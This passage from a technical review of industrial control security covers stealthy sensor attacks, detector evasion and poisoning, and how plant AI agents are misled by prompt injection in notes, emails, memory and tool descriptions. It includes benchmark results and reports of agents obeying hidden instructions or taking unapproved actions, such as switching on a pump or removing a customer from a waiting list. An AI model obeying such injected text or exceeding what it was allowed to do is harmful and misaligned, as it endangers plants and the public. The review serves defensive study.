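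Mattos and colleagues compared PASAD with the cumulative-sum test on a simulated fluoridation process, using a model that earlier researchers had fitted to data from a drinking water plant in Malaysia. The simulated attacker sat between the controller and the plant, changed the fluoride concentration and falsified the readings to hide the change. The researchers ran 10,201 simulations, one for each combination of 101 attack sizes and 101 errors in the attacker's model. The attacks changed the target concentration by up to 100% in either direction, and the model errors were up to 10%. Each detector's threshold was slightly above its highest score in runs without an attack, so neither raised a false alarm in those runs.

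Both detectors did better when the attack was larger or the attacker's model was less accurate. PASAD's results changed smoothly with both factors. The cumulative-sum test was more sensitive in some cases where the attacker's model error was small, but it missed attacks in an irregular pattern. In one example both detectors raised an alarm, but the cumulative-sum test did so much later and barely crossed its threshold.

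The researchers then fixed the model error at 5% and varied the noise over four orders of magnitude. Noise helps the attacker because it can hide the trace of an attack and means the defender must tolerate larger deviations. PASAD handled the noise better and needed only a new threshold at each level, whereas the cumulative-sum test also needed a new allowance.

These results favour PASAD for this process, but they do not show how often it would detect a covert attack on a working plant. The simulation had one controlled quantity, the same random noise in every run and no outside disturbances. The attacker knew the process delay exactly, and a single multiplying factor represented all the errors in the attacker's model. The cumulative-sum test used one rule to set its allowance in the main comparison, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The researchers also say their theory does not explain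 PASAD's advantage.

Real attacks on water systems have been much cruder. Mattos and colleagues reviewed 30 publicly known incidents from the past 11 years and found none that contaminated the water supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control. At a Norwegian dam in 2025, attackers reportedly tried to enter a value of 999%, which any physics check would catch. Mattos and colleagues found only indirect evidence that attackers had studied how a plant responds to commands. They suspect investigators lack the means to detect such study, but the tactic may also be rare.

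### Measuring a detector by the harm it allows

A detection rate is of little use against an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. That attacker always stays just below the threshold, so the detection rate is zero at every setting. Urbina and colleagues instead calculate, for each setting, how far an undetected attacker can push the process in a given time and how long the plant runs on average between false alarms. The better of two detectors allows less harm for the same average time between false alarms.

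This measure was applied to a tank in SWaT, the Singapore testbed. The PLC closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. To cause a spill, the attacker had to hide a difference of more than 0.3 m between the real and reported levels before the reported level reached 0.8 m. The threshold test prevented spills only at settings that caused many false alarms, while the cumulative-sum test prevented spills with an expected 170 minutes between false alarms.

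Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable. That is still eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank, and a plant with 50 similar checks would have more than 400. The estimate is also based on only eight hours without attacks, during which the detector would have raised about three false alarms at that setting.

A better model also reduced the possible harm. In another part of the testbed, the attacker forged the acidity reading so that the plant would keep adding acid. Below a pH of 5, the water could damage filters and pipes. With a linear model, the attacker could reach that point unnoticed in less than three minutes. The most detailed nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model prevented it.

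The controller can limit some attacks. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which an attacker manipulated an actuator to change the grid's frequency. A controller that responded only to the current error left a lasting deviation. One that also added up past errors eventually brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, although the attacker could still cause a large temporary change. Adding up past errors did not help against forged sensor readings, which had the same long-term effect with either controller.

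Attackers can also take advantage of false alarms. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that an attack that never triggers the detector stops its usual false alarms, and an operator might notice their absence. A more careful attacker triggers alarms at the normal rate. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses this kind of attacker as its model of a realistic advanced threat. Operators who routinely dismiss alarms would be especially vulnerable to it.

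### Sensors that the attacker cannot reach

An independent sensor gives the defender a reading that the attacker has not forged. Erba and Tippenhauer compare a replay attack to old security-camera footage of a public place. Anyone who can check the weather there may notice that it doesn't match the footage. On the tank, a second level sensor with its own wire and display would expose both the drift and the replay. But if it shared the first sensor's PLC and network, an attacker might only have to forge one more value.

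Existing sensors can provide some of this protection because many measurements in a plant rise and fall together. Urbina and colleagues recorded network traffic at a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers and found thousands of strongly related pairs of signals. When an attacker had compromised only one signal in a pair, a model that used both signals limited undetected manipulation more than a model of one signal did.

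Extra sensors cost money to install and calibrate, and even without an attack, two of them can give different readings and cause a false alarm. A simple device such as the float switch avoids much of this expense, but it responds at only one level, so it would not reveal that the tank was emptying.

### Secret test signals and their cost

Defenders can also add small random variations to the commands and check whether the readings respond, a technique called physical watermarking. On the tank, the PLC might secretly raise or lower the inflow by 0.3 litres per second, choosing at random every ten seconds. Each change would move the real level by about 3 mm from where it would otherwise have been. Replayed readings would reflect an older random sequence, which would not match the current one.

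The test signal is useful because a replay can otherwise become harder to detect as it continues. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), the statistical evidence of a replay fades to zero without a test signal, but with one it stays above a minimum that grows in proportion to the signal's strength. A stronger signal also disturbs the process more. The paper's example accepts a 40% increase in control cost, a non-monetary score that combines deviations from the target with actuator effort.

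Some designs degrade control less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) tested one that varies a time delay in the feedback, using a system with flow pumps. The control cost was 0.79 without a test signal and 1.04 with added random noise. Varying the delay gave 0.87, about 10% more than with no test signal, and detected the replay faster. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) described the usual design problem as choosing the signal that gives the best chance of detection within a fixed limit on lost performance.

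Another way to use less of the signal is to strengthen it only when something looks wrong. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust the signal for machine-tool controllers. They tested it on a physical stepper motor by replaying old position readings while reversing the control signal. The detector's estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples.

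In their sensitivity tests, reducing the signal's maximum strength to a quarter cut its energy use by about two-thirds but raised the average detection delay from about one step to more than 16, with wide variation between runs. The motor test is encouraging because it used real hardware, but a motor responds far faster than a water tank. In a slow process, the defender may have to wait much longer for the readings to show a response.

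Test signals work best against replay. They are less useful against a slow-bias attack, which adds a small error to live readings that still contain the correct response to the signal. A covert attacker with a good model subtracts only the effects of the attack, so those readings also contain the correct response. For attackers who control both sensors and actuators, *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) recommends secretly changing how part of the system behaves, or attaching an extra device whose behaviour changes on a secret schedule. This makes the attacker's model less accurate, so the attack leaves a larger trace in the readings. Plant operators have to keep that schedule secret and make sure that every variation is safe.

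Detecting a forgery also leaves operators with readings they can no longer trust. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) combines a secret signal with a cumulative-sum test for machines that steer by camera. The controller switches to a damped stop if the evidence of an attack persists. Stopping may be safe for such a machine, but closing the tank's inlet could leave customers without water. Urbina and colleagues argue that designers should judge an automatic response by what happens after a false alarm, and make sure it cannot push the process into an unsafe state.

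## Deceiving and corrupting learned anomaly detectors

Learned detectors depend on recordings of normal operation, which gives attackers two new options. They can choose false readings that resemble those recordings, or they can corrupt the recordings.

### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Many learned detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. A typical autoencoder compresses the readings in a narrow middle layer, so it can reproduce them accurately only if it has learned how they usually vary together. On the tank, it might learn that the level rises when inflow exceeds outflow. If the level then falls while the inlet is open and nobody is drawing water, the autoencoder will probably reconstruct the readings poorly, because that combination never occurred in training.

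Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied a detector that summarises the mismatch as a single number:

reconstruction error = average over all sensors of (reading − reconstructed reading)²

The detector averages this error over a short window and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that 99.5% of the errors in the normal training data fell below it.

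A small reconstruction error means that the readings resemble normal operation, but they may still be false. An attacker only has to find readings that the network reproduces well, whatever the real state of the plant. Averaging the error over sensors also helps the attacker. If one of 43 sensors gives a badly wrong reading, averaging divides its squared error by 43, although the average rises further if the wrong value also spoils the reconstruction of other sensors.

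### What the attacker can alter, know and compute

Erba and colleagues tried to hide attacks from this detector by altering readings in transit from the PLCs. They used BATADAL, a simulated city water network with 43 signals, and WADI, a real water distribution testbed at the university that hosts SWaT. The detector monitored 82 of WADI's sensors.

The study compared two kinds of attacker. An informed attacker knew the model and its thresholds, and could test false readings on a copy. An uninformed attacker knew only that the plant used a reconstruction-based detector, and could not experiment on it because a failed attempt might raise an alarm. This attacker instead trained a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. The study also tested a plain replay of old readings.

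| Concealment | Attack samples detected, BATADAL | Attack samples detected, WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| Informed attacker, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| Uninformed attacker, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
| Replay, sensors of one PLC | 36% | 64% |
| Informed attacker, sensors of one PLC | 34% | 12% |
| Uninformed attacker, sensors of one PLC | 34% | 36% |

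Replay required no computation and worked at least as well as the other methods when the attacker controlled every sensor, but it became unreliable with fewer sensors. On BATADAL, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 signals usually made an attack easier to detect than leaving the readings unchanged, because the old values were inconsistent with the live ones. Replaying only the sensors of a single PLC was an exception. The informed attacker needed far less access and could cut detection on WADI to 12% by changing only four of the 82 sensors.

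The attacker also has to produce false readings quickly, because WADI reports once a second. The uninformed attacker's network took about five milliseconds to produce each set, while the informed attacker's search took 0.6 seconds on average and varied enough that it would sometimes have been late. Just 16 hours of normal WADI recordings were enough for an uninformed attacker who controlled every sensor to cut detection to 24%.

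The researchers then ran the detector live on WADI and manipulated the process in five ways. The detector missed one manipulation when nothing was concealed, and all five when either attacker altered all the readings. The test shows that the calculations are fast enough for a real plant. It doesn't show how hard it would be to gain control of so many signals, because the team only simulated intercepting the readings.

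### Forgeries that ignore the process

In a separate study, Erba and Tippenhauer found that some detectors fail against much cruder forgeries. They tested four detectors that learn from data and contain no physical equations. The attacker replaced the readings with each sensor's long-term average, with random noise with roughly the usual mean and spread, or with a replay of earlier readings.

When every reading in the plant was frozen, three of the four detectors almost never detected the attack, though an operator would probably notice the frozen readings. PASAD, which did well against covert attacks on the simulated fluoridation process, detected 63% of attack samples on one SWaT level sensor before the forgery and 6% after it. The detection rate fell from 28% to zero for a detector based on the cumulative-sum test, and from 47% to 0.05% for one that extracts rules from past data. Many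 of that detector's rules apply only when something in the plant changes, so frozen readings never triggered them. Freezing only four of 43 signals cut its detection rate to 1.4%.

The fourth detector was a classifier that examined three sensors together and compared their readings with those 100 time steps later. It still caught every attack sample when the attacker used constant values or noise. Only replaying all three sensors defeated it completely, and it detected 77% when the attacker replayed two. A constant forgery worked once the researchers removed the comparison over time, and all the forgeries worked once they reduced the detector to one sensor. Its resistance therefore came from checking both how sensors relate to one another and how their readings change.

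That result comes from three sensors in a simulator, so a larger plant might be harder to protect this way. The researchers also had to rebuild two of the other detectors from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce one detector's original results on SWaT and WADI. The original versions might have done somewhat better, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

### Evading a learned detector and fixed rules together

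Plants often combine a learned detector with fixed rules, called invariants, that should hold in normal operation. One SWaT rule requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds after the raw water tank falls to 500 mm. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could get past both defences. The attacker had full knowledge of the neural network but could only check whether data passed the rules.

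Distorting the sensor and actuator values cut the network's accuracy on SWaT from 89% to 29%, but the rules flagged 88% of the distorted samples. The attacker then searched for actuator values that satisfied the rules. With these values, the rules raised no alarm, and the network's accuracy was 40%.

These accuracy figures overstate how stealthy the attack was, because much of the drop came from false alarms that the attacker caused by distorting normal data. In the final test, the network still flagged 76% of attack samples, compared with 86% before any distortion, but only 14% of its alarms were genuine. An operator who receives about six false alarms for every real one may stop responding, which would help an attacker who does not mind being detected. Jia and colleagues did not test whether the distorted commands could still damage the plant.

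### Why retraining lets a patient attacker in

A plant's normal behaviour changes as pumps wear out, customers use more water and staff adjust setpoints. A detector trained on last year's data may raise so many false alarms that it becomes useless. Retraining on recent data solves this, but it lets anyone who controls a sensor influence what the detector treats as normal.

Suppose a tank's level usually stays between 550 and 650 mm, and an attacker wants the detector to accept a false reading of 400 mm. A sudden drop would raise an alarm, and the plant would leave that data out of the next training run. A patient attacker lowers the reading by too little to raise an alarm, waits until retraining has made the new value look normal, and then lowers it again.

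In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) tested this approach on simulated versions of seven SWaT attacks, all of which falsified a tank level. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew the detector and its retraining schedule, but had to send the same false values to the PLC and the detector.

Two of the seven attacks changed the reading gradually and needed only one or two poisoned data sequences at the original threshold. The researchers repeated these two and one abrupt attack with the threshold halved. One of the gradual attacks then failed whenever the detector examined ten or more samples at a time, and the abrupt one needed up to 39 poisoned sequences. With the simpler of two poisoning methods, the other six attacks succeeded at every sequence length tested.

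The defences had little downside on this data. The threshold could be lowered to a quarter of its original value without causing false alarms. Examining longer sequences reduced the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, on a scale from 0 to 1) by 2–4%. The time that poisoning takes is another obstacle for the attacker. Many attacks needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, and changes in the plant might undo the attacker's work before it was finished. But the researchers did not try the attack on a working plant, so they could not measure how often that would happen.

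### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Training data can also become contaminated all at once, for example if someone alters the historian or exports a period that included an unnoticed attack. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026, compares how such contamination affects eleven detectors on SWaT. The researchers added attack samples equal to 1–10% of the size of the normal training data, choosing them either at random or for their similarity to normal data. In a separate test, they added noise to normal samples. They did not contaminate the data used for setting thresholds or for testing.

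| Detector | What it compares | F1 after clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a 30-sample sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training samples | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby training samples | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one sample | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 0.648 |
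| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Reconstruction by a linear model | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | How common each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to groups of normal samples | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a sample | 0.733 | 0.000 |
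| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that scored highest on clean data also had the five largest drops in score. One randomly chosen attack sample for every 100 normal ones lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. Adding noise to normal samples made little difference, though the researchers tried only one strength of noise.

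Detectors that rely on nearby samples are easy to corrupt because a single attack sample in the training data gives similar attacks a close neighbour. The test probably exaggerates this weakness. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recording at random, so a test sample could come from the same attack as a contaminated training sample, only a second later. Samples from a different attack would have fewer close neighbours. The comparison is therefore better evidence that clean scores do not predict robustness than of how much performance a detector would lose in a real plant.

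Principal component analysis and the support vector machine are sensible choices when plant operators cannot be sure their training data is clean, because they score only about 0.07 below the best detector on clean data and drop little further when the data is contaminated. Contamination did not lower the isolation forest's score, but that detector missed 42% of attack samples even after clean training.

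### An attacker who obeys the known invariants

Physical invariants can also help screen training data. Nijsse, Su and colleagues tested this in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (September 2026) on several plants that train one detector together. In federated learning, each plant trains on its own recordings and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This keeps the recordings private, but the coordinator cannot see whether a plant has trained on attacks labelled as normal.

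The researchers derived rules from clean SWaT data. Some rules link a pump's state to the flow it should produce, and others are tank balances like that in the tank example. The coordinator rejects a plant's batch of training data if more than 1% of the rows break a rule. The plant can use a cryptographic proof to show that a batch complies without revealing the readings. To simulate ten plants, three of them malicious, the researchers divided one SWaT recording into ten periods.

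Without the rules, when the model changes were averaged in the ordinary way, the malicious plants reduced detection of their chosen attacks by 11.7 percentage points. The overall F1 score did not fall, so a defender who monitored only that score would have missed the damage.

An adaptive attacker who knew every rule and its tolerance then altered the poisoned data just enough to comply. This change alone reduced the damage by about 55%, because the altered data resembled the intended attack less closely. Rejecting the batches that still broke the rules raised the total reduction to 78% (95% confidence interval: 57% to 97%). These figures combine five methods of merging the plants' updates.

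The remaining damage came largely from altered batches that satisfied the rules, which happened in 38 of 60 cases. In one altered batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, although the plant treats only about one. A simple range check would have caught that value, but an attacker who knew about the check could probably adapt to it too.

How much the rules help depends on what the plant measures. The 78% result used nine rules, which together detect 20 of 35 recorded SWaT attacks. With five rules, which detect 12, rejecting batches brought no significant benefit beyond forced compliance. The researchers adopted the nine rules after the five had missed a ten-hour attack, so a plant that chose its rules in advance might do worse. On WADI, where customer demand is unmetered, the rules covered only three of 14 attacks. They were almost useless on a boiler and turbine testbed.

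A malicious plant could also evade the check by submitting honest data for inspection and training on different data, because the proof does not tie the model update to the inspected batch. A plant that trains its own detector does not have this problem, since it can inspect the data it uses. Checking data against invariants before each retraining may therefore suit a single plant better, though Nijsse and colleagues did not test that case.

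### Why recorded attacks do not measure evasion

A recent detector shows how easily a good result on recorded attacks can be mistaken for resistance to evasion. Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, built a digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts its readings. The detector compares the last 60 residuals with their normal distribution. For a single sensor, its score simplifies to:

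score = ½ × [v/σ² − 1 + m²/σ² + ln(σ²/v)]

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the recent residuals, and σ² is their variance in normal operation. The score is zero when m = 0 and v = σ², and it rises as either m or v moves away from these values. The full version also measures whether the residuals of different sensors vary together as they do in normal operation.

In one SWaT attack that manipulated a water level, the digital twin raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, while two learned detectors, TranAD and USAD, took 88.0 and 112.5 seconds. If the tank were gaining half a litre per second, the water would be about 22 mm lower at the digital twin's alarm than at TranAD's, which could matter if the level were already close to the limit.

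However, the comparison covers only one attack. The published margins of error come from varying the threshold or the networks' starting values, so they do not measure how the delay would vary between attacks. Kreso and colleagues chose this attack partly because they considered it the longest multi-stage attack in the data, at more than eight minutes. Nijsse and colleagues describe a ten-hour attack in the same dataset, so the choice may be less representative than it seems.

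More importantly, this attack, like every other in the SWaT recording, took place about ten years before the detector existed, so the attacker could not adapt to it. An attacker who knew the digital twin and controlled enough sensors could keep the score close to zero by choosing readings whose residuals had the usual mean, variance and correlations. Kreso and colleagues did not test such an attack, which might be hard to sustain with only a few sensors.

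In Erba and colleagues' experiments on WADI, the detector caught 68% of attack samples in the original recording, but only 7% once the informed attacker had altered the readings. The underlying attacks on the process were the same. A test of evasion therefore has to let the attacker respond to the detector, and it has to state what that attacker knows and can change. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the detector works on the recorded attacks.

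### Adversarial training and varied detectors

Adversarial training adds deceptive examples to the training data so that a model learns to recognise them. Erba and colleagues point out that this does not suit a detector trained only on normal data, because it has no attack class to learn. Developers can train a separate classifier instead, but results so far are weak.

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) combined 112,480 deceptive samples with normal SWaT data, trained three classifiers and reported an accuracy of 95%. The best classifier raised no false alarms but detected only 63% of attack rows. Another detected none of the 53,900 attack rows but still had 88% accuracy because most of the test data was normal. Its reported recall was 1.0 because the researchers counted normal rows as the class to detect.

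The test also provides little evidence about new attacks. Mustafa and colleagues made the deceptive samples by altering recorded attacks, then tested the classifiers on the unaltered recording of those same attacks. They therefore did not measure whether an attacker could evade the retrained models.

Jia and colleagues tested their classifiers on distorted data and found that the classifiers often failed when the distortion differed from the kind used in training. On SWaT, a neural network trained on 10% sensor noise did no better than guessing on 1% noise. The reverse, training on 1% noise and testing on 10%, worked better, and results on WADI were generally better. Adversarial training may therefore help against a known evasion method, but an attacker can use a different one.

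Using several detectors makes evasion harder if they fail in different ways. Using different types of neural network may not be enough. The uninformed attacker's method in the study by Erba and colleagues also worked against two other types of network it was not designed for. Kravchik and colleagues had more success by pairing a detector that examined two samples at a time with one that examined 22. In a test on artificial signals, poisoning one detector alone took five or eight sequences, depending on the detector, while poisoning both took 62.

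A plant could combine detectors that depend on different data. For example, it could run an autoencoder beside a balance check that uses flow meters on a separate network. It could also run a fixed copy of the autoencoder, trained on old, protected recordings, beside the one it retrains. An attacker who gradually poisoned the retrained model would still have to get past the fixed copy. Combining detectors would produce more false alarms, because any of them can raise one, and the fixed copy will raise more as the plant changes.

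## Misleading the plant's own AI agents

An attacker can mislead a plant's AI agent by placing text where the agent will read it, such as in a maintenance note, an alarm message, an email or a vendor manual. The attacker may not have to forge any sensor readings, because the agent sends a real command, the equipment carries it out, and the sensors report the result correctly.

### Why language models confuse data with instructions

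A language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one stream of text. For the tank's agent, that stream contains the operator's standing instruction to choose a setpoint, yesterday's levels and the technicians' notes. Developers can put markers around the notes, but the markers are text too, and models learn in training to follow instructions wherever they appear. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them.

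*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into an input field. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's input, so the database never treats the input as a command. This works because database queries have a formal grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so developers cannot separate commands from input in the same way inside a model.

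Injected text can change the agent's written reply and, according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), can also change which tool the agent selects, which values it supplies and how it interprets the results.

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2025), demonstrates the problem on a mock-up of a Siemens supervisory system. A freely available program let Anthropic's Claude read and write the mock-up's process values. The researcher gave Claude an email attachment that looked like a request for a pay rise but also contained text invisible to a human reader. The researcher asked only for a summary, but Claude also issued a command to switch on a pump. In the scenario, the engineer was tired of confirmation requests and had told the program to accept all such commands. The demonstration shows how an email can affect equipment when the same assistant handles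 both, but a single demonstration on a 2025 model doesn't establish a success rate.

### A false maintenance note on the tank

Suppose the false maintenance note in the tank example reports a crack in the wall, 520 mm above the floor, and recommends keeping the water below it until the repair. The next morning the agent reads the note and lowers the setpoint from 600 to 500 mm. The PLC accepts the command because 500 mm is within the permitted band, and it reduces the inflow until the tank holds 100 litres less. The low-level alarm does not sound because the water is still well above the 300 mm threshold.

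Network rules miss the attack because the command is authorised, and the physics check misses it because the level really falls. The learned detector probably misses it too, unless the agent rarely changes the setpoint by that much at once.

A monitor on the agent trace has more evidence, because the trace contains the note, the readings and the tool call. If the wall leaked above 520 mm, the tank would have lost water that the flow meters did not record, and the residuals at 600 mm would have been negative. Residuals near zero suggest that the note is wrong or that the leak is too small to measure. Searching the note for injected commands would be less useful, because the note contains a false claim and a sensible recommendation, which a careful human operator might also have believed.

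A false note does not prove an attack, since a technician may have mistaken condensation for a leak. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) points out that malicious and accidental changes to power grid records can look the same. Investigators need evidence from outside the note, such as which account entered it, whether that technician remembers writing it, and whether anyone ordered a repair. Text invisible to human readers is stronger evidence of an attack, because a technician has little honest reason to hide part of a note.

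### Poisoned memory, tampered tools and permitted steps

Some agents store conclusions from earlier work and retrieve them later. *SEAL* (2026) lists this memory, along with tool descriptions, among the places where attackers can put instructions. On the tank, a false note in March might lead the agent to record that weekend demand is low. The agent could then keep the level at 500 mm every weekend, long after someone deletes the note. The trace for a weekend in June would contain the stored conclusion but not the note behind it.

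Investigators can distinguish poisoning from an honest mistake only if the plant has recorded where each memory came from. If a suspect memory traces back to a genuine note that the agent summarised badly, it is probably a mistake. An unknown source, or a change outside the agent's normal work, suggests tampering. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends logging the source, signature and trust level of each new document, and every change to the index the agent searches. These records can also expose a poisoned document before the agent uses it.

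Attackers can also mislead an agent through its tools. An agent learns what a tool does from a written description, often supplied through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. An attacker can alter the description to mislead the model, or alter the tool's code to change a command after the model has issued it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a malicious description can lead to unauthorised actions even when the program asks users for approval. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), the success rate of such descriptions ranged from 0% to 100% across seven programs that connect models to tools. This range suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on the program. The programs included a desktop assistant and a coding tool, so the rates are weak evidence about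 industrial products.

To investigate a suspected tool, the plant can compare the tool's code and description with the approved versions, and the agent trace with the network record. If the agent requested 650 mm and the PLC received 500 mm, something changed the value on the way. That could be a programming error, especially if the tool matches the vendor's signed release. An unapproved change to the tool points more strongly to an attacker.

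A series of individually permitted steps can also cause harm. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a routine task, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. In a water works, an agent that manages ten tanks might lower the level in each from 700 to 500 mm on the morning before a planned supply interruption. Every command would stay within the limit for its tank, but the town would lose 2,000 litres of reserve.

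An agent can cause similar harm without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had wanted a booking but had not approved those steps. The trace in such a case should link the actions to the user's own request. Ten setpoint changes that all follow from one unverified document would be more suspicious, particularly if the demand forecast did not justify them.

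### Tests on simulated industrial agents

Two 2026 studies measured how often attackers can mislead agents in industrial roles. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. The attacker could send messages as an outsider, a supposed colleague, a vendor or a compromised assistant, and could adapt them over up to ten turns. An attack succeeded if the plant lost at least one of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this without using a model's judgement.

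When the attacker composed new messages for each team, the plant lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Impersonating someone in authority was the most effective strategy in these tailored attacks. In a separate test that replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, the attacks succeeded in 8.7% to 12.1% of sessions, depending on the model. The lower rates are consistent with tailored attacks working better, although the two tests used different sets of sessions.

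Added protections had mixed effects. Ten guardrails reduced the GPT team's losses from 27.1% to 20.2% of sessions, but the Claude team's rose slightly, from 36.4% to 38.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails could check only structured requests, while the Claude agents often put harmful decisions in ordinary prose. With the guardrails on and the plant running normally, adding a safety adviser cut the GPT team's losses from 20.8% to 1.4% but increased the Claude team's from 33.3% to 43.1%. Each of those figures comes from 72 sessions with one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The simulator was also a simplified text model, so the study is better evidence about agents' decisions than about reactors.

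Xia's agents did much better on a different task, deciding whether solar installations on a simulated power grid could export more electricity without pushing the voltage above its limit. An attacker had falsified the solar units' data to make unsafe requests look safe. Without any enforced check, three current Claude models usually consulted independent customer meters, and none of their decisions caused a violation.

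Xia then added a note, from the company managing the solar units, that told the agents they did not need to verify the data. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. These rates are low, but Xia used the same note throughout and tested each model only once per case. An attacker who revised the note after every failure might have done better.

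### How injection filters fare against adaptive attackers

A plant might try to remove injected instructions before the agent acts on them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Ten dealt with prompt injection, and the other two mainly addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's restrictions.

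The researchers attacked the defended model by repeatedly trying some text, scoring the result and using the score to revise the text. Depending on the defence, they automated this with reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, or gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input affects the output). They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
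|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to screen text | Above 90% |
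| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 95% |

The remaining injection defence, Data Sentinel, gives the model a secret test phrase to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The attack got past it every time and made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON did somewhat better when the attacker did not know how it worked, but 76% of attacks still succeeded. On selected scenarios and defences, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

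These attackers were deliberately strong. Against the screening models, for example, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a plant would not give an outsider. The results show that the filters cannot guarantee protection, but not how often a real attack would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Models have since become harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to conceal what it had done, so an operator who read only the agent's daily summary would miss such an attack.

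A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

Stronger models are also more effective attackers. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for injections that worked, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The most resistant model they tested, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 of 100 scenarios, while three open-weight models each withstood it in one. With a limit of 150 attempts, Argon withstood the attack in 87 scenarios when the attackers ran on Argon, and in all 100 when they ran on weaker Gemini models.

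The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so the deployed product may be more resistant. In a smaller test with those defences on, another version of the attack succeeded against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, with at most 25 attempts per scenario.

All of these filter and model tests used coding agents or assistants for tasks such as email, so the results may not carry over to plants. The attackers in the tests could usually see how the agent responded, whereas someone who inserts a malicious maintenance note may never learn whether the setpoint changed. An attacker could practise on the same model elsewhere, but would have to guess what instructions and tools the plant's agent has. But screening may be harder in a plant. Genuine maintenance notes often contain instructions, such as to keep a tank below a certain level, so a filter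 that blocks every instruction would also block useful information.

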